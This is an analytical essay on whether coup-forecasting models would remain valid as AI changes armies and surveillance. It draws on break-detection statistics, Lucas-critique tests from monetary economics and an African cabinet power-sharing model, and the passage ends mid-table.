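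There may also be more than one break, for example one when AI surveillance arrives and another when AI replaces soldiers. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for finding several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, it finds the dates that leave the smallest total error, then tests whether one more break improves the fit by more than chance would. They developed it for linear regressions, and it needs enough data in each period between breaks to estimate that period's coefficients.

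In 2009, Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi tested the forecasts instead of the coefficients. They subtract a model's average error on the data used to fit it from its error on each new case. If the average difference is positive and larger than chance would produce, the forecasts have broken down. This test suits a forecaster who mainly wants to know whether to keep trusting a model. But overfitting produces the same result as a real change, so the test could not settle the argument over the 2010 instability model.

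The way researchers sample cases can also hide a break. Goldstone and colleagues looked for differences between years and found none that were significant. But they sampled three stable cases for every onset, so onsets made up a quarter of each year's cases however common instability was in the world, and the comparison could hardly reveal a change in the base rate.

### Why a vanished coefficient could go unnoticed

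In the simplest case, the date of the break is known and only the recession coefficient b changes. The invented risks from the beginning were 3.9 percent in an ordinary year and 7.6 percent after a recession, so b is 0.7. If a forecaster has 5,000 country-years of old data, a fifth of them after recessions, the standard error of b is about 0.14.

Now suppose AI removes the recession effect completely in forty countries, and the forecaster watches them for ten years. That gives 400 country-years, with about 12 attempts in ordinary years and three after recessions. The standard error of the new b is roughly

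√(1/12.5 + 1/3.1 + 1/307 + 1/77) ≈ 0.65

The two standard errors combine to 0.66, barely less than the true change of 0.7. A conventional test detects a change only if the estimate is nearly twice its standard error, so the forecaster would detect this one a little less than one time in five. Raising that chance to four in five would take about ten times as much new data, which would take a century to collect from these forty countries.

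That example uses countries where coups are fairly common. But the states that can afford to automate their armies first may be ones where coups almost never happen. In those states, a forecaster has almost no chance of estimating b and can only count coup attempts and check whether there are more than expected.

### How long it would take to notice more coups

Imagine forty stable countries, each with a 0.2 percent risk of a coup attempt per year. Over ten years, one would expect

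40 · 10 · 0.002 = 0.8 attempts

If attempts are independent of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible total. With an average of m, the chance of exactly k attempts is

e^(−m) · m^k / k!

For m = 0.8, the chances of zero, one and two attempts are 45, 36 and 14 percent, which leaves just under 5 percent for three or more. A forecaster who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm should therefore announce a change only after three attempts.

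Suppose that AI has in fact multiplied the risk by five, to 1 percent a year. The expected number of attempts in ten years is now four, and the chance of at least three is 76 percent. After a whole decade of a fivefold risk, the test would still miss the change about one time in four. Over shorter periods it does much worse:

| Years observed | Expected attempts, no change | Expected attempts, fivefold risk | Attempts needed for an alarm | Chance of detecting the change |
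|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 8 | 5 | 0.90 |

(The chance dips slightly at five years because two attempts are no longer rare enough to justify an alarm, and the test has to wait for a third.)

A fivefold rise is a large change. If the risk only doubled, the chance of detecting the change after ten years would be 22 percent. The chance would also be 22 percent if the risk rose fivefold in ten of the forty countries and did not change in the rest, which may be closer to how AI would spread.

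The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows the old risk exactly. At 0.2 percent, forty countries would have about four attempts in fifty years, too few to rule out a true risk of 0.4 percent. At that higher risk, there would be a 22 percent chance of three or more attempts in a decade even if nothing had changed. The levels in published forecasts are no easier to check. Nygård and colleagues say their model put the probability of civil war in the United States at around 10 percent for each year since 2010. If the years were independent, there would still be a 39 percent chance of nine peaceful ones in a row, so the peace of 2010–18 is only weak evidence against the forecast.

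Coups also come in clusters. According to Cebotari and colleagues, about 65 percent of coups since 1950 followed one in an adjacent country within the previous five years, either because coups spread or because neighbours share the same troubles. Three attempts in one region are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting change than the Poisson formula implies, and a careful forecaster would wait for more before concluding that one had occurred.

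Even the recent wave of coups is not clear evidence of a new worldwide rate. There were 15 attempts between January 2020 and early September 2023, compared with about 11 expected at the rate of the 2010s. At that rate, 15 or more would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. The increase is more striking in sub-Saharan Africa, where all but one of the attempts took place, but choosing the region after seeing the coups exaggerates the evidence for a change, as does choosing the date that way.

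A falling risk can be just as hard to detect. In the forty stable countries, ten years without a coup attempt would be unremarkable, so a forecaster could not tell whether AI surveillance had made them any safer. A fall would be detectable sooner in coup-prone countries. If forty countries each had a risk of 4 percent a year and surveillance halved it, a similar test would detect the fall with probability 0.43 after five years and 0.72 after ten. Ward and Beger worried about this kind of downward drift. If the true average was three attempts a year and the model predicted five, one year of data would reveal the error about one time in five, and four years of data would reveal it a little more than half the time.

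A break test can also count only attempts that have already happened. If the risk rose fivefold, the forty stable countries would average one attempt every two and a half years. The third attempt, which sets off the ten-year alarm, would come after about seven and a half years on average.

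## How much have parameters shifted when economic policy changed?

Economists have had far better chances than coup forecasters to test whether the Lucas critique matters in practice, because central banks have at times clearly changed how they set interest rates. Most early tests found little sign that equations fitted to earlier data failed after such a change, but later work suggests that some of those tests were too weak to detect a failure.

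### A change of policy at the Federal Reserve

Monetary economists often describe a central bank's behaviour with a rule such as

interest rate = g · inflation + h · output gap

A central bank's rule for setting interest rates can be written as interest rate = g × inflation + h × output gap (leaving out a constant). The output gap is how far output is above or below the level the economy can sustain, and g and h are part of what Lucas called λ. For the US Federal Reserve, the economist John Taylor estimated g at 0.81 for 1960–79 and 1.53 for 1987–97, so the Fed's response to inflation almost doubled. Yet simple equations that predict output and inflation from past data often looked stable across the change.

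Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to explain how both could be true. He simulated economies where the critique applies by design, because people base their spending and prices partly on forecasts of policy. Each simulation ran for 120 quarters under an early Fed rule and another 120 under a later one. Rudebusch then fitted the simple equations to each half and ran a Chow test, which checks for a break at a known date. He did this 5,000 times for each of the nine combinations of three pairs of rules and three degrees of forward-looking behaviour.

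If nothing had changed, the test would have indicated a break in about 5 percent of samples. The median across the combinations was 6 percent and the highest figure was 15.8 percent. The figures were this low even though the simulated households and firms recognised the new rule at once and Rudebusch knew its date, both of which made a break easier to detect. When he roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest figure rose to about 45 percent.

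How far a coefficient shifts is roughly the product of two terms:

change in θ ≈ (sensitivity of θ to λ) · (change in λ)

Rudebusch thought the Fed's changes were substantial, so he attributed the stability to the coefficients' low sensitivity to policy. He also judged that the coefficients differed too little to matter much economically, but his own averages give reason to doubt this for one of them. In the middle one of his three forward-looking economies, the estimated effect of interest rates on output averaged 0.03 under a version of Taylor's early rule and 0.10 under the later one. Thirty years of data are too noisy to reveal that difference, but a central bank that still relied on the early estimate under the later rule would greatly underestimate how much its interest rates affect output.

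Estrella and Fuhrer tested real data instead, using US quarterly figures from 1966 to 1997. They compared a backward-looking model with two models built from deep parameters, in which households and firms plan ahead. They fitted each model separately to the years before and after October 1979, when the Fed under Paul Volcker changed its methods, and calculated how often chance alone would produce so large a difference between the two periods:

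| Model | Chance of so large a difference if the parameters had not changed |
|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 |
| Forward-looking | Less than one in a trillion |
| Forward-looking, with shocks that persist | 0.0015 |

The models designed to hold when policy changed were the ones that failed, partly because they described the economy badly. After 1979, the simpler forward-looking model's predictions of inflation tended to fall when actual inflation rose. Its instability came entirely from its intercepts, much as the clearest change in coup models has been in the base rate. The backward-looking model also failed at least one test. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched it for a break at an unknown date, they found one in 1983 that chance would produce only about 2 percent of the time.

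### Testing for super-exogeneity

Other economists tested the critique by looking for super-exogeneity. They modelled the policy variable and looked for dates when its behaviour changed. They then estimated how people respond to that variable and checked whether the response changed at the same dates. If it did not, the equation was invariant to that change in policy.

In the three-equation example from the beginning, a rise in λ from 0.3 to 0.9 should raise the slope from 0.6 to 1.8. If a researcher confirms that λ tripled but finds that the slope is still 0.6, then people did not revise their forecasts as Lucas supposed, and the old equation remained usable. If λ had never changed, a constant slope would not be evidence for or against the critique.

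Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found "virtually no evidence" that supported the critique empirically. Their own example of an equation that passed the super-exogeneity test was British demand for money, and they reported that numerous other studies had reached similar results. But many economists who cited Lucas had not tested his argument. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, the categories in the review included articles that mentioned Lucas only in passing and articles that assumed he was right.

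### Could the tests have found a shift?

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique was quantitatively important, then ran the super-exogeneity test on the simulated data. In small samples, the test could not detect the problem. Many of the passes that Ericsson and Irons counted may therefore be weak evidence against the critique.

Rudebusch objects that Lindé's type of model reproduces real business cycles poorly. He also doubts that weak tests explain the stability he found, because similar tests detect breaks in the Fed's own rule and in several forward-looking models. This is a fair reply about tests in general, but it doesn't show that they could detect a shift in the particular equations that looked stable.

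In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) identified a reason the tests might fail. A change of policy can alter the size of an equation's random errors as well as its coefficients, but the usual tests assume that the errors are equally large before and after. US inflation and output became much steadier after the early 1980s. Suppose that both the errors and the predictor varied three times as much before a change as after it, with the same number of observations in each period. A test that averages the errors over both periods would then overstate the standard error of the change in the coefficient by two-thirds, so it could easily miss a real shift. When Lubik and Surico allowed for unequal errors, they found shifts in the coefficients in both simulated data and actual US data.

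Their simulations also included a change that Rudebusch's left out. In their simulated 1970s, the Fed raised interest rates by only 0.4 points for each point of inflation. If a central bank in such a model responds less than about one for one, expectations of inflation can become self-fulfilling, so crossing that threshold changes how the economy behaves. Rudebusch's method required a stable economy, so he raised the two early estimates of g that were below one, 0.81 and 0.86, to 1.1. Lubik and Surico say that their argument about the tests doesn't depend on crossing the threshold, but Rudebusch's result covers only policy changes that don't cross it.

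### Modest interventions

A small change of policy might not alter people's behaviour, even if a large one would. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, tried to work out how far a central bank can depart from its usual behaviour before an old model becomes unreliable. In their model, policy switches at random between regimes of low and high money growth. People can't see which regime they are in, so they infer it from the growth they observe, using Bayes' rule.

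An intervention then has two effects. The direct effect is what would happen if people kept their beliefs about the regime, and an old model can forecast it. The other effect comes from people changing those beliefs, and an old model misses it. Leeper and Zha measure whether the direct effect is unusually large by historical standards:

modesty score = (c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + c_K e_K) / √(c₁² + c₂² + … + c_K²)

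Here e₁ to e_K are the policy surprises in months 1 to K, measured in standard deviations, and each c is the effect of a one-standard-deviation surprise in the corresponding month on the outcome at the end. The denominator is the typical size of the effect that ordinary random surprises would produce. An intervention is modest if the absolute value of its score is well below 2.

Three examples show how much the timing matters, measured by the effect on output after four years. In Leeper and Zha's model, money growth averages about 3 percent a year in one regime and 13 percent in the other, and people start out 98 percent sure that they are in the low-growth regime.

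| Surprise increases in money growth | Modesty score for output | Effect of changed beliefs on output |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 of a standard deviation every month for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 1/3 of a standard deviation every month for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 standard deviations a month for 4 months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |

The effects in the last column are in the same units as the scores. The top and bottom rows have the same total surprise. The huge but brief surprise leads people to believe for a few months that the regime has changed, but they return to their old belief once it stops. The small but persistent surprise gradually reduces their confidence in the low-growth regime to 4 percent, and this change in belief cancels out the direct effect on output.

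Leeper and Zha also applied the score to actual decisions. In September 1990 the Fed's main interest rate was 8.2 percent. Holding it there for four years would have scored −7.1 for output, because the Fed would normally have cut the rate as the economy weakened. Raising it to almost 9 percent over the next four months would have been modest, with scores between −1.5 and 0.04. They estimated that this would still have raised the chance of a recession in 1991 from 27 percent, under the policy the Fed actually followed, to 53 percent. So an old model can still forecast the effects of a modest intervention, even when those effects are large.

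A high score means only that people's beliefs might change. When Leeper and Zha made the two regimes more alike, with money growth of 6.4 and 9.4 percent as in US data, 48 months of the larger persistent surprise barely changed those beliefs.

### Comparing policies without a structural model

Recent work has gone further and shown how to forecast the effects of some large policy changes without knowing people's aims and constraints. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, observe that in many economic models people care only about the path of interest rates they expect, not whether it comes from a new rule or from exceptions to the old one. A researcher who knows how people responded to past exceptions, including announcements about later years, can therefore combine those responses to imitate a new rule.

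Suppose a surprise that raised interest rates by one point for this year only lowered this year's output by 0.4 percent. News that rates would be one point higher next year lowered this year's output by 0.2 percent. If a new policy leads people to expect rates one point higher this year and half a point higher next year, this year's output should fall by

0.4 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5 percent

The calculation respects the Lucas critique because it accounts for how people respond to what they expect next year. An exact answer for a long period would require evidence on a separate surprise for every future date. McKay and Wolf had two series of past monetary surprises, one with brief effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects. They used these to study how the economy would respond to an investment shock under several alternative rules. They could approximate most of the rules closely,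 but not a fixed interest rate.

The method has two main conditions. Effects must be linear, so doubling a change doubles its effect. And policy must influence people only through the expected path of the policy instrument, which rules out cases where the government knows something people try to infer from its actions. McKay and Wolf add that the method suits changes in how a central bank responds to shocks better than changes in the economy's long-run state, such as a new inflation target.

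A coup forecaster who treated the use of AI in the army as the policy instrument would violate all of these conditions. Officers may know much less than the government or a developer about whom an AI system will obey. Replacing soldiers permanently would also change the long-run state of the army. The effects would probably not be linear either. In the p^n model with p = 0.6, cutting the number of required cooperators from five to four raises a plot's chance of success by about five percentage points. A forecaster who assumed that each later cut would add the same amount would predict a 34 percent chance of success for a plotter who needed nobody, but the model gives that plotter a 100 percent chance.

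### Which uses of AI would be modest?

An AI system that drafts an army's reports is probably a modest intervention, unless officers take it as the first step towards replacing them.

Using AI to replace a unit whose refusal could stop a coup, such as a presidential guard, is not a modest change. It reduces the number of people a plotter needs, and it changes what other officers expect, because they can no longer count on the guard to resist. An economist's old model can forecast the direct effect of an unusual interest rate, since the data contain many changes in rates. A coup model can forecast neither effect of an AI guard, because no coup data include one. A forecaster could not calculate a modesty score either, because the score's denominator is based on past variation, and guards have never varied in this way.

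Leeper and Zha's result about persistence weakens the case that gradual adoption of AI would keep the old models valid. If every surprise has the same lasting effect, K surprises of size e together have a score of e·√K. A change of half a standard deviation a year, always in the same direction, would reach a score of 2 after 16 years. A forecaster who compared each year only with the one before would get 0.5 every time and see no reason to worry.

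Their reassurance about brief interventions also applies poorly to coups. Four months of wild money growth hardly matter for output four years later, but a coup can succeed in one night. If a government put AI-controlled units in charge of the capital for a single week of emergency, that might give a plotter enough time to seize power.

### Why stable economic equations are weak evidence about coups

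Economists had far more informative data than coup forecasters do. Rudebusch's simulations covered 240 quarters, each with a new measurement of output and inflation, while 240 country-years would contain about ten coup attempts at a base rate of 4 percent. Yet his tests usually missed shifts he had built into the simulated economy, even when the date of the shift was known. If a coup forecaster ran similar tests and found no break, that would be even weaker evidence of stability.

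The policy changes were also familiar. Rudebusch warns that an equation that held through past changes may not hold under policies outside historical experience, and Estrella and Fuhrer make the same point about shifts that have not yet occurred.

Coup coefficients may also be more sensitive than those in economic models. In the p^n model, halving the number of people a plotter needs halves the growth coefficient. But in most of Rudebusch's simulations, nearly doubling the Fed's response to inflation changed the main coefficients on past output and inflation by less than a tenth. The difference would be smaller if officers mostly follow one another, as Singh found.

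Most importantly, the same kinds of people made the decisions before and after each change of monetary policy. Households still chose how much to spend and firms still set prices, so the coefficients could change only to the extent that those people changed their behaviour. The monetary studies are therefore somewhat relevant to AI surveillance, which leaves officers in place and changes what they expect, but almost irrelevant to AI that takes over the officers' work.

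Better evidence would come from armies in which the number of people a plotter needs has already changed, as it did in Mobutu's Zaire. A researcher could apply the logic of super-exogeneity by finding when leaders divided their armies and checking whether the growth coefficient changed afterwards. Apart from the small number of coups, the main difficulty is that a change in the coefficient might mostly reflect the danger that led a leader to divide the army, rather than the new forces.

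## Can a structural model of coups supply parameters that last?

Lucas's remedy was to model the choices behind a coefficient and estimate quantities that stay the same when circumstances change. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2012), in *How Is Power Shared In Africa?*, did this for the threat of coups in fifteen African countries, without using data on coups. They assumed that leaders hand out ministries partly to keep potential plotters loyal. If so, the way a leader divides the cabinet shows how much he must give potential plotters to keep them loyal, and therefore how dangerous they would be. This method avoids the shortage of cases that coup forecasters face, because a country has a cabinet every year whether or not anyone tries to overthrow the government. They had 11,749 observations, one for each ethnic group in each country and year.

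### The leader's problem

In the model, a country consists of ethnic groups of different sizes. Each group has a small elite, and every member of an elite controls the support of the same number of ordinary people. A leader from one group decides which other elites get ministries and how many. Ministries bring patronage, such as control over jobs and contracts, and the model sets its total value at 1 a year. The leader faces two dangers: groups left out of the government may start a revolution, and people inside it may stage a coup. (The letters r and γ, used earlier for other things, have new meanings here.)

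Excluded elites can simply wait. Each year there is a chance ε that the leader loses power for some outside reason, such as illness, and the choice of a successor then gives everyone a fresh chance of office, worth T. Or they can revolt. All the excluded groups then fight together, and their chance of winning, s, equals their share of the population. Win or lose, the fighting reduces the value of government patronage to a fraction r of what it was. If W is the value of waiting, the excluded elites stay quiet as long as

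s · rT + (1 − s) · rW ≤ W

When people value next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, W equals δεT / (1 − δ(1 − ε)), and the condition simplifies to

s ≤ [(1 − r) / r] · [δε / (1 − δ)]

Francois and colleagues assumed a δ of 0.95 and estimated ε at 0.115. With these values and an r of 0.9, a leader can safely exclude about 24 percent of the population. When r is higher, a revolution destroys less, so excluded groups have less to lose by fighting and the leader must include more of them.

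The leader also has to pay the elites who are included. Each year one insider gets an opportunity to attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability γ however large the insider's group is. (The paper's example is slipping cyanide into the leader's cup.) A loyal insider receives x a year. A successful plotter receives x̄, the amount that goes to each elite member of the leader's own group, plus F, the private gains of being leader. A failed plotter gets nothing for as long as the leader survives. All three incomes last until the leader of the day loses power, which has the same probability every year, and everyone then gets the same fresh chance T. These common parts cancel, so the insider only has to compare x with γ(x̄ + F). A leader who pays no more than necessary sets the two equal:

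x = γ(x̄ + F)

An insider's pay therefore equals the chance that a coup succeeds multiplied by the yearly value of leading. Members of large groups can be paid less each, because any of them who became leader would have to share the spoils with more people. So leaders fill their governments with the largest groups first.

Suppose five groups of equal size are in the government, including the leader's. If each of the other four receives x, the leader's group keeps 1 − 4x, and the payment rule gives

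x = γ(1 + F) / (1 + 4γ)

With γ at 0.35 and F at 0.3, each of the four insiders gets 19 percent of the patronage and the leader's group keeps 24 percent. If γ falls by a quarter, the insiders are less dangerous and accept 17 percent each, which leaves 33 percent for the leader's group.

### What the cabinets showed

Francois and colleagues took the names of African ministers from yearbooks for 1960 to 2004 and identified the ethnic group of more than 90 percent of them, using biographical databases, web searches and sometimes local experts. The cabinets were far more inclusive than the common picture of one-man rule suggests. A group with one percentage point more of the population held about 0.77 points more of the posts, and the leader's own group held about 11 points more than its size alone would predict.

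They tested their bargaining model against two simpler ones. In one, leaders pick ministers at random from the whole population to appear fair, and in the other, the leader's group takes everything. The bargaining model fitted much better than either, except in the few democratic years, when the random-choice model did better after the test adjusted for its having fewer parameters.

In the ten countries where the estimates were usable, γ averaged about 35 percent. Data from the Center for Systemic Peace put the success rate of actual coup attempts in the sample's countries and years at 31.9 percent. The two figures are strikingly close, given that γ was estimated entirely from cabinet lists, but both are averages. The country estimates range from 9 percent in Guinea to 77 percent in Ghana, and Ghana's has a standard error of 38 percentage points.

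The other countries show why γ is hard to measure. For Benin, Cameroon and Gabon, the best fit combined a γ of practically zero with an F billions or trillions of times the country's total patronage. For Uganda, γ was 1 and F was practically zero. A tiny chance of an enormous prize justifies the same patronage as a good chance of a modest one, so it is often impossible to distinguish the two from the makeup of cabinets. In the five-group example, a γ of 0.2 with an F of 0.71 produces exactly the same cabinet as a γ of 0.35 with an F of 0.3. Only differences in how leaders treat large and small groups can separate γ from F, and these differences were sometimes too small.

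The most relevant test for a forecaster used estimates from 1960–80 to predict the cabinets of 1980–2004. These are the averages without Liberia:

| 1980–2004 | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Population share of the groups in government | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| Posts held by the leader's group | 24.1% | 19.1% |
| Posts held by the largest group | 23.5% | 21.1% |

Francois and colleagues regard this as a precise fit, and it is a respectable one. But the averages for the whole period imply that coalitions covered about 75 or 76 percent of the population before 1980 and that leaders' groups held about 22 percent of the posts. A forecaster who assumed that nothing would change would have done about as well as the model on coalition size and better on leaders' shares. The model's advantage, which these averages don't show, is that it can predict how posts should move when the leader's group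 changes. Different groups led most of the countries after 1980.

### Liberia

The model failed badly for Liberia. Until a coup in 1980, Americo-Liberians, whose ancestors were mostly freed American slaves, held around half of the cabinet posts but made up only about 4 percent of the population. Under the revolution condition, a government that excluded so many people should have faced constant revolt. The estimation could fit the country only by making F negative, as if leading Liberia were a burden.

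Francois and colleagues explain that Americo-Liberians had military and economic advantages, and foreign support, that the model leaves out. They treat Liberia as a case outside the model's assumptions, which is reasonable for a study of ordinary African coalitions. But Liberia may be the most informative of the fifteen countries for a forecaster interested in AI, because it is the one where the government's strength clearly did not depend on how many people supported it, and the model could not account for that.

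### What the model can do that a regression can't

A structural model lets a researcher change one parameter and work out how everyone would respond. Francois and colleagues did this with their 1960–80 estimates. When they cut γ by 25 percent, the average share of posts going to the leader's group in 1980–2004 rose from 24.1 to 34 percent. The same groups stayed in government, but the others got a smaller share of posts. Cutting F by 25 percent had a similar effect, raising the leader's group's share to 30 percent.

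Cutting r by only 10 percent, which makes revolutions more destructive, had a much larger effect. Coalitions shrank from 76.3 to 48.3 percent of the population, and the leader's group took 56.2 percent of the posts. This is because, under the revolution condition, a leader can safely exclude 51 percent of the population when r is 0.81, compared with 24 percent when r is 0.9.

The model is most reliable when a change plausibly leaves γ and r unaltered. In 1956 the people of British Togoland voted to join what became Ghana. In the *Supplement to "How Is Power Shared in Africa?"* (2015), Francois, Rainer and Trebbi calculate what would have happened if the territory had joined Togo instead. Togo's largest group, the Ewe, would have grown from 22 to 27.3 percent of the population, and its predicted share of cabinet posts from 23.5 to 27.4 percent. No regression on Togo's own history could have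 estimated the effect of a border that never existed. The model can, because moving a border changes the sizes of the groups, which the model already includes, without changing how coups work.

### Have γ and r stayed the same?

Hurwicz's definition, under which a relation is structural only for a stated set of changes, suggests looking for a change that might have moved these parameters. The end of the Cold War is a good candidate, since many African governments lost or gained foreign backers. The supplement contains separate estimates for 1960–90 and 1991–2004:

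| Country | γ, 1960–90 | γ, 1991–2004 | r, 1960–90 | r, 1991–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.840 | 0.969 |
| Sierra Leone | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.902 | 0.963 |
| Guinea | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.922 | 0.989 |
| Nigeria | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| Republic of Congo | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.933 | 0.907 |

In all five countries the change in γ is more than two and a half times its standard error. The small changes in r have large effects. With each period's own ε, a leader of Togo could safely exclude about 42 percent of the population before 1991 but only about 10 percent afterwards. Estimated r rose in 13 of the 15 countries, which may be why the model fitted on 1960–80 predicted smaller coalitions than later leaders built.

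Some of the movement in γ probably comes from poor measurement. Guinea's γ is 0.51 in the early period and 0.21 in the later one, but 0.09 when Francois and colleagues fit the model to all the years together. When they count only the most powerful ministries, such as defence and finance, it is 0.41. A coup's chance of success can't depend on which ministries a researcher counts, so the estimate of γ must be picking up something else. The estimate of r also depends on the value assumed for δ. If δ were set at 0.90 instead of 0.95, with the same ε, a coalition that implies an r of 0.90 would imply one of about 0.81.

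Whichever explanation is right, a forecaster in 2000 could not have relied on the 1960–90 values for these countries. The upheaval in those years was political, and soldiers, ministers and officials did much the same jobs before and after it.

### Why ministers become dangerous

γ is the same for every insider in this model, and it does not depend on how long the insider has been in government. The same economists relaxed that assumption in a later paper. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014), in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, begin with an odd fact about the same fifteen countries. A leader's risk of losing power is about 17 percent in the first year and roughly half that by the tenth. Ministers face the opposite pattern. Between their first and fifth years under one leader, their yearly risk of dismissal typically rises by about half, and in some countries it later drops.

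They explain this with a minister's growing capacity for a coup. Each year in office adds a random amount of useful connections, and a minister whose total reaches a threshold, set at 1, is able to attempt a coup. Suppose the average gain is 0.2 a year. Under the distribution they use, 12 percent of ministers would reach the threshold within three years and 44 percent within five. Whether a minister who can attempt a coup also wants to depends on whether

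γ · (value of being leader) > value of remaining a minister

The leader watches both sides of this comparison and dismisses any minister who has the means to stage a coup and has, or will ever have, the motive. A minister who would plot next year would also plot today to avoid being dismissed first, so the leader cannot safely wait. Some ministers eventually reach a "safe date" after which they prefer to stay loyal, because a new leader's position is fragile and an experienced minister has a good job to lose. The leader then has no reason to fear them, which explains the later drop in dismissals.

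This model explains why time in office matters, but its γ is even less constant. Francois and colleagues estimate a separate γ for each leader because they expect the chance of coup success to vary from one government to the next. That is sensible for explaining past dismissals, but the model therefore gives no γ for a leader who has not yet taken office. They also had to give Congo its own rate of unexplained dismissals, 35 percent a year instead of 10, and they attribute the difference to peculiarities of Mobutu's government.

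### What AI would do to γ

γ describes how coups work, and that is just what AI might change. It is also less basic than it looks. A minister who poisons the leader may act alone, but most plotters need other people, and γ then summarises whether those people would cooperate. In the p^n model, with each person willing with probability 0.6, a plot that needs two people succeeds 36 percent of the time, almost exactly the average γ. If AI did the work of one of them, γ would rise to 60 percent. So γ is open to the same objection that Lucas made to θ. It stands in for the decisions of people whom the model never mentions.

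In the five-group example, every insider demands more as γ rises, and the leader's group gets what is left. At a γ of 0.4, all five groups receive exactly 20 percent of the posts. Above that, no division makes everyone prefer loyalty, because the leader's own elite would gain by plotting. A rise in γ from 0.35 to just over 0.4 is therefore enough to destroy the arrangement that kept the government safe. Francois and colleagues prove more generally that a government without coups or revolutions is possible only if patronage is valuable enough.

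AI surveillance would have the opposite effect. If it cut γ by a quarter, leaders could keep about a third of the posts for their own group and still be safe. Martínez Pérez found that power became more personal as surveillance spread, which fits this prediction, but also that ruling coalitions shrank. In this model, a lower γ does not change the coalition's size, so a smaller coalition would instead point to a weaker threat of revolution. A structural model is useful here because it separates two effects of surveillance that a regression on coups would merge.

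AI might also give insiders very different chances of success. If one minister controlled the army's AI systems, that minister's γ could be 0.9 while everyone else's was close to zero. With F still at 0.3 and a successor who would face the same problem, this minister would get 62 percent of all patronage under the payment rule, and the leader's group would get 38 percent. Few leaders would accept that, and they would more likely keep the systems under their own control, a choice the model does not include.

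The later paper's measure of danger would also become less reliable. It uses years in office as a proxy for useful connections, because a minister used to need years to get to know the right people. If AI tools doubled the average yearly gain to 0.4, the share of ministers able to attempt a coup within three years would rise from 12 to 54 percent. Leaders would respond by dismissing ministers sooner, so ministers' careers would be shorter, but coups might not become more common. If AI let a new ruler govern without winning anyone over, new governments would no longer be fragile. Being leader would then be worth more from the first day, and some ministers would never reach a safe date.

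### Counting people when machines fight

A deeper problem is that the revolution condition measures each side's strength by counting people. An elite earns a place in government by bringing followers who would fight for the leader. Francois and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula in which a divided side fights less effectively, but that formula counts people too.

Suppose a government acquires machines that fight as well as M people and always obey the leader. If everyone in a population P takes a side, and the excluded groups number N, their chance of winning falls from N/P to

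s = N / (P + M)

With r at 0.9, the leader needs to keep s below about 24 percent. In a population of 100, without machines, that means excluding at most 24 people:

| Machine force (M) | People the leader can safely exclude, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24 |
| 100 | 49 |
| 200 | 73 |
| 300 | 97 |

A researcher who kept using the old formula and saw half the population excluded without a revolt would conclude that r had fallen from 0.9 to about 0.82, meaning that revolutions had become more destructive. But r would not have changed. This error would matter for the next forecast, because r is supposed to describe the damage done by fighting, while a single purchase of machines could double M. If rebels captured or hacked the machines, M would move to their side of the formula, and even a large coalition might not be safe.

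Liberia before 1980 looks much like a country with a large M that came from foreign support instead of machines. A forecaster could try to estimate M from such cases by working out how much outside strength would explain the size of each coalition. This would at least show whether the amended formula works, though not how many people an AI-controlled unit is worth.

### A coup model without coups

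Even with the right γ and r, the main model could not forecast coups. Its leaders know γ and always give others enough to deter a preventable coup, so nobody attempts one. Francois and colleagues ensure this by assuming that falling victim to a coup is so bad for leaders that none would risk it. Real coups enter only through ε, the 11.5 percent yearly chance that a leader loses power for outside reasons, which they estimate as a single figure for all fifteen countries. A revised version of *The Dictator's Inner Circle* also treats coups that a leader cannot prevent, perhaps because the plotters act irrationally, as outside shocks. The models therefore predict who sits in the cabinet and for how long, but not which country will have a coup next year.

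One way to bring coups back into the model would be to let leaders make mistakes. Because leaders in the model pay insiders the bare minimum, a small error is enough. In the five-group example, a leader who believes that γ is 0.35 pays each insider 19.0 percent. If γ has risen to 0.38 without the leader noticing, loyalty costs 19.6 percent, and the next insider with an opportunity for a coup will take it. Coups would then depend less on the level of γ than on how fast it changes and how well leaders track it. That resembles Lucas's distinction between an announced rule and a piecemeal change that people at first mistake for noise. It also suggests that coups could be more likely while AI is spreading through a state than afterward, provided leaders can still afford the new price of loyalty. Nobody has estimated such a version, which would require data on what leaders believed.

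Dorsch and Maarek do include coups in their model, in which elites remove leaders to head off revolutions. Suppose citizens think their leader is as likely to be good as bad at extracting wealth without wrecking the economy, and then see a slump that is three times as likely under a bad leader. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the leader is good falls to 25 percent. If citizens revolt whenever that chance drops below 30 percent, the elite has a reason to act first, since a new leader chosen at random brings it back to 50 percent. Slumps of different sizes arrive by chance, so the model implies a coup rate, which depends on how much citizens stand to lose by revolting. If AI policing raised that loss enough to lower the threshold to 20 percent, the same slump would no longer lead to a coup.

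That is closer to what a forecaster needs. But Dorsch and Maarek tested their account with a regression, which found that popular unrest in sub-Saharan Africa makes coups more likely. They did not estimate the cost of revolt or the threshold, so their model indicates whether AI policing would raise or lower coup risk, but not by how much.

### Choosing the inputs

A forecaster can still use these models to check whether a story about AI hangs together. The table below applies the payment rule, with F at 0.3 and groups of equal size, to four situations:

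| Chance of coup success (γ) | Groups in government | Each other group's share | Leader's group's share | Can the leader deter every coup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 5 | 19% | 24% | Yes |
| 0.26 (AI surveillance) | 5 | 17% | 33% | Yes |
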